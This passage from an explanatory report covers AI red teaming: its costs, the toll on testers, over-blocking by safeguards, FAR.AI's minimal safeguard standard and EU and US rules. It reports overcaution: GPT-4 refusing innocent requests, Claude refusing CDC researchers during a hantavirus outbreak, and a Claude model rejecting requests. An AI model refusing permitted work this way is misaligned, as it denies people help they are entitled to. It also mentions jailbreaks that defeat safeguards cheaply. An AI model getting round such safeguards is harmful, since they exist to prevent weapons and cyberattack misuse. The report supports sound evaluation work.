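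The researchers also thought the field was concentrating on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with outputs that people disagree about, such as offensive language, and 19 only with outputs the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked personal data and phishing material. The distinction is less clear than that, because even phishing material can have a legitimate use. The university in Braunschweig trained its own staff by sending them phishing emails written by a model.

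Other critics don't object to red teaming but think companies expect too much of it. Majumdar and colleagues call it a small part of a larger set of tools and want it to cover how people develop and use a whole system, not only the model's outputs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in reply to such scepticism, and they accept that the work "will never be complete". If the purpose is to make attacks harder rather than to certify that a product is safe, a later jailbreak doesn't prove that the exercise was pointless. This is a good answer to anyone who expects perfect protection, but they answer the complaint about repairs less well. They explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and that the product teams have their own resources to fix them, yet their case studies describe faults the team found and give no count of how many Microsoft fixed.

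The 2024 review proposes a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, to keep red teaming from being done only for show. They include which version of the model is being tested, what resources the testers have, what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for each repair.

### Money, time and disturbing material

Simple tests are cheap; Cisco's cost $50. Expert work costs far more, though companies seldom say how much. Two of the six early exercises continued for six or seven months before release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it launched GPT-4, partly because it feared that a race between companies would lower safety standards. For a company whose competitors release a new model every few months, such a delay may be a bigger drawback than the expense.

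Testers also have to read the material they obtain from models, even when the attacks are automated, because somebody has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues automated all the attacks in their 2026 study but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. *Reality Check* calls for psychological protection to be in place before testers enrol. For the workers who labelled sensitive material for GPT-4, OpenAI used suppliers that required breaks and could blur images or show them in greyscale.

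### When safeguards block the wrong people

A developer that judges its safeguards only by attack success rates can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The early version of GPT-4 sometimes refused innocent requests as well as answering harmful ones. The 2024 review mentions models that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

Refusing biology questions can do serious harm. According to The Next Web, Claude refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were dealing with a hantavirus outbreak. The brief account doesn't establish how much the refusals slowed the response, but the researchers had a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous virus, and delays could matter.

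Fortune (2026) reported on a backlash in June over requests that Claude Fable 5 rejected or passed to a weaker model. The restrictions covered more than weapons, and some were meant to stop foreign rivals from using Claude to improve their computer chips. Anthropic replied that its limits did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine learning work.

Developers can reduce over-blocking if they test for it. SecureBio scores dangerous and harmless biology prompts separately, so a model can't do well by refusing them all. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the few most dangerous subjects, let verified researchers discuss risky ones, and keep ordinary biology open to everyone. A government virologist could then get answers that the same model would refuse to give an anonymous customer. The company would have to check its customers' identities, which would cost money and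 reduce their privacy.

### A minimum standard

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models or decide how much to strengthen them as models improve.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the July 2026 leaderboard, lists common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them. A model meets the standard if no "known or readily discoverable" attack of these kinds can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences to achieve this. Several leading models did not meet the standard when FAR.AI published it.

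A model that meets the standard in *AI Security Leaderboard* may still be insecure, because the list leaves out many attacks and every harm outside those fields. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already block with publicly described methods. The standard therefore measures only whether a developer has kept up with its competitors, and leaves open the hard question of how much security is enough. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

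The standard doesn't cover harmless requests, so a model that refused every question would pass. It also needs to define "reliably" with a number, because a jailbreak that works on 60% of requests falls short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal one but would be good enough for most criminals. And a developer could train its model against the published techniques without making it much safer against others. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise the list, which should reduce this problem.

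### What the rules require

Of the main rules for advanced AI in Europe and the United States, only the European Union's clearly require adversarial testing. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document such tests to find and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which lists red teaming among the accepted evaluation methods and, with some exceptions, calls for independent evaluators to take part. Those that don't sign the code must still do the testing the Act requires. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public system for producing the kind of evidence the code calls for.

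American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. The law doesn't require a red-teaming exercise. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

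Illinois goes further with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An audit differs from red teaming because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without trying to break the model.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Adversarial testing |
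|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Required by the Act |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not prescribed; disclosure of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Not prescribed; mainly disclosure |
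| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar disclosure; yearly independent audits from 2028 | Not prescribed; outside audit |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors | No published requirement; outside audit |

Disclosure can still encourage testing. A company that has to publish its testing methods will be embarrassed to admit that it has none, and SB 53 also requires it to follow the framework it publishes. But a company could follow a framework that commits it to little and release a model whose safeguards an outsider can defeat for $58.

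The White House commitments cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.
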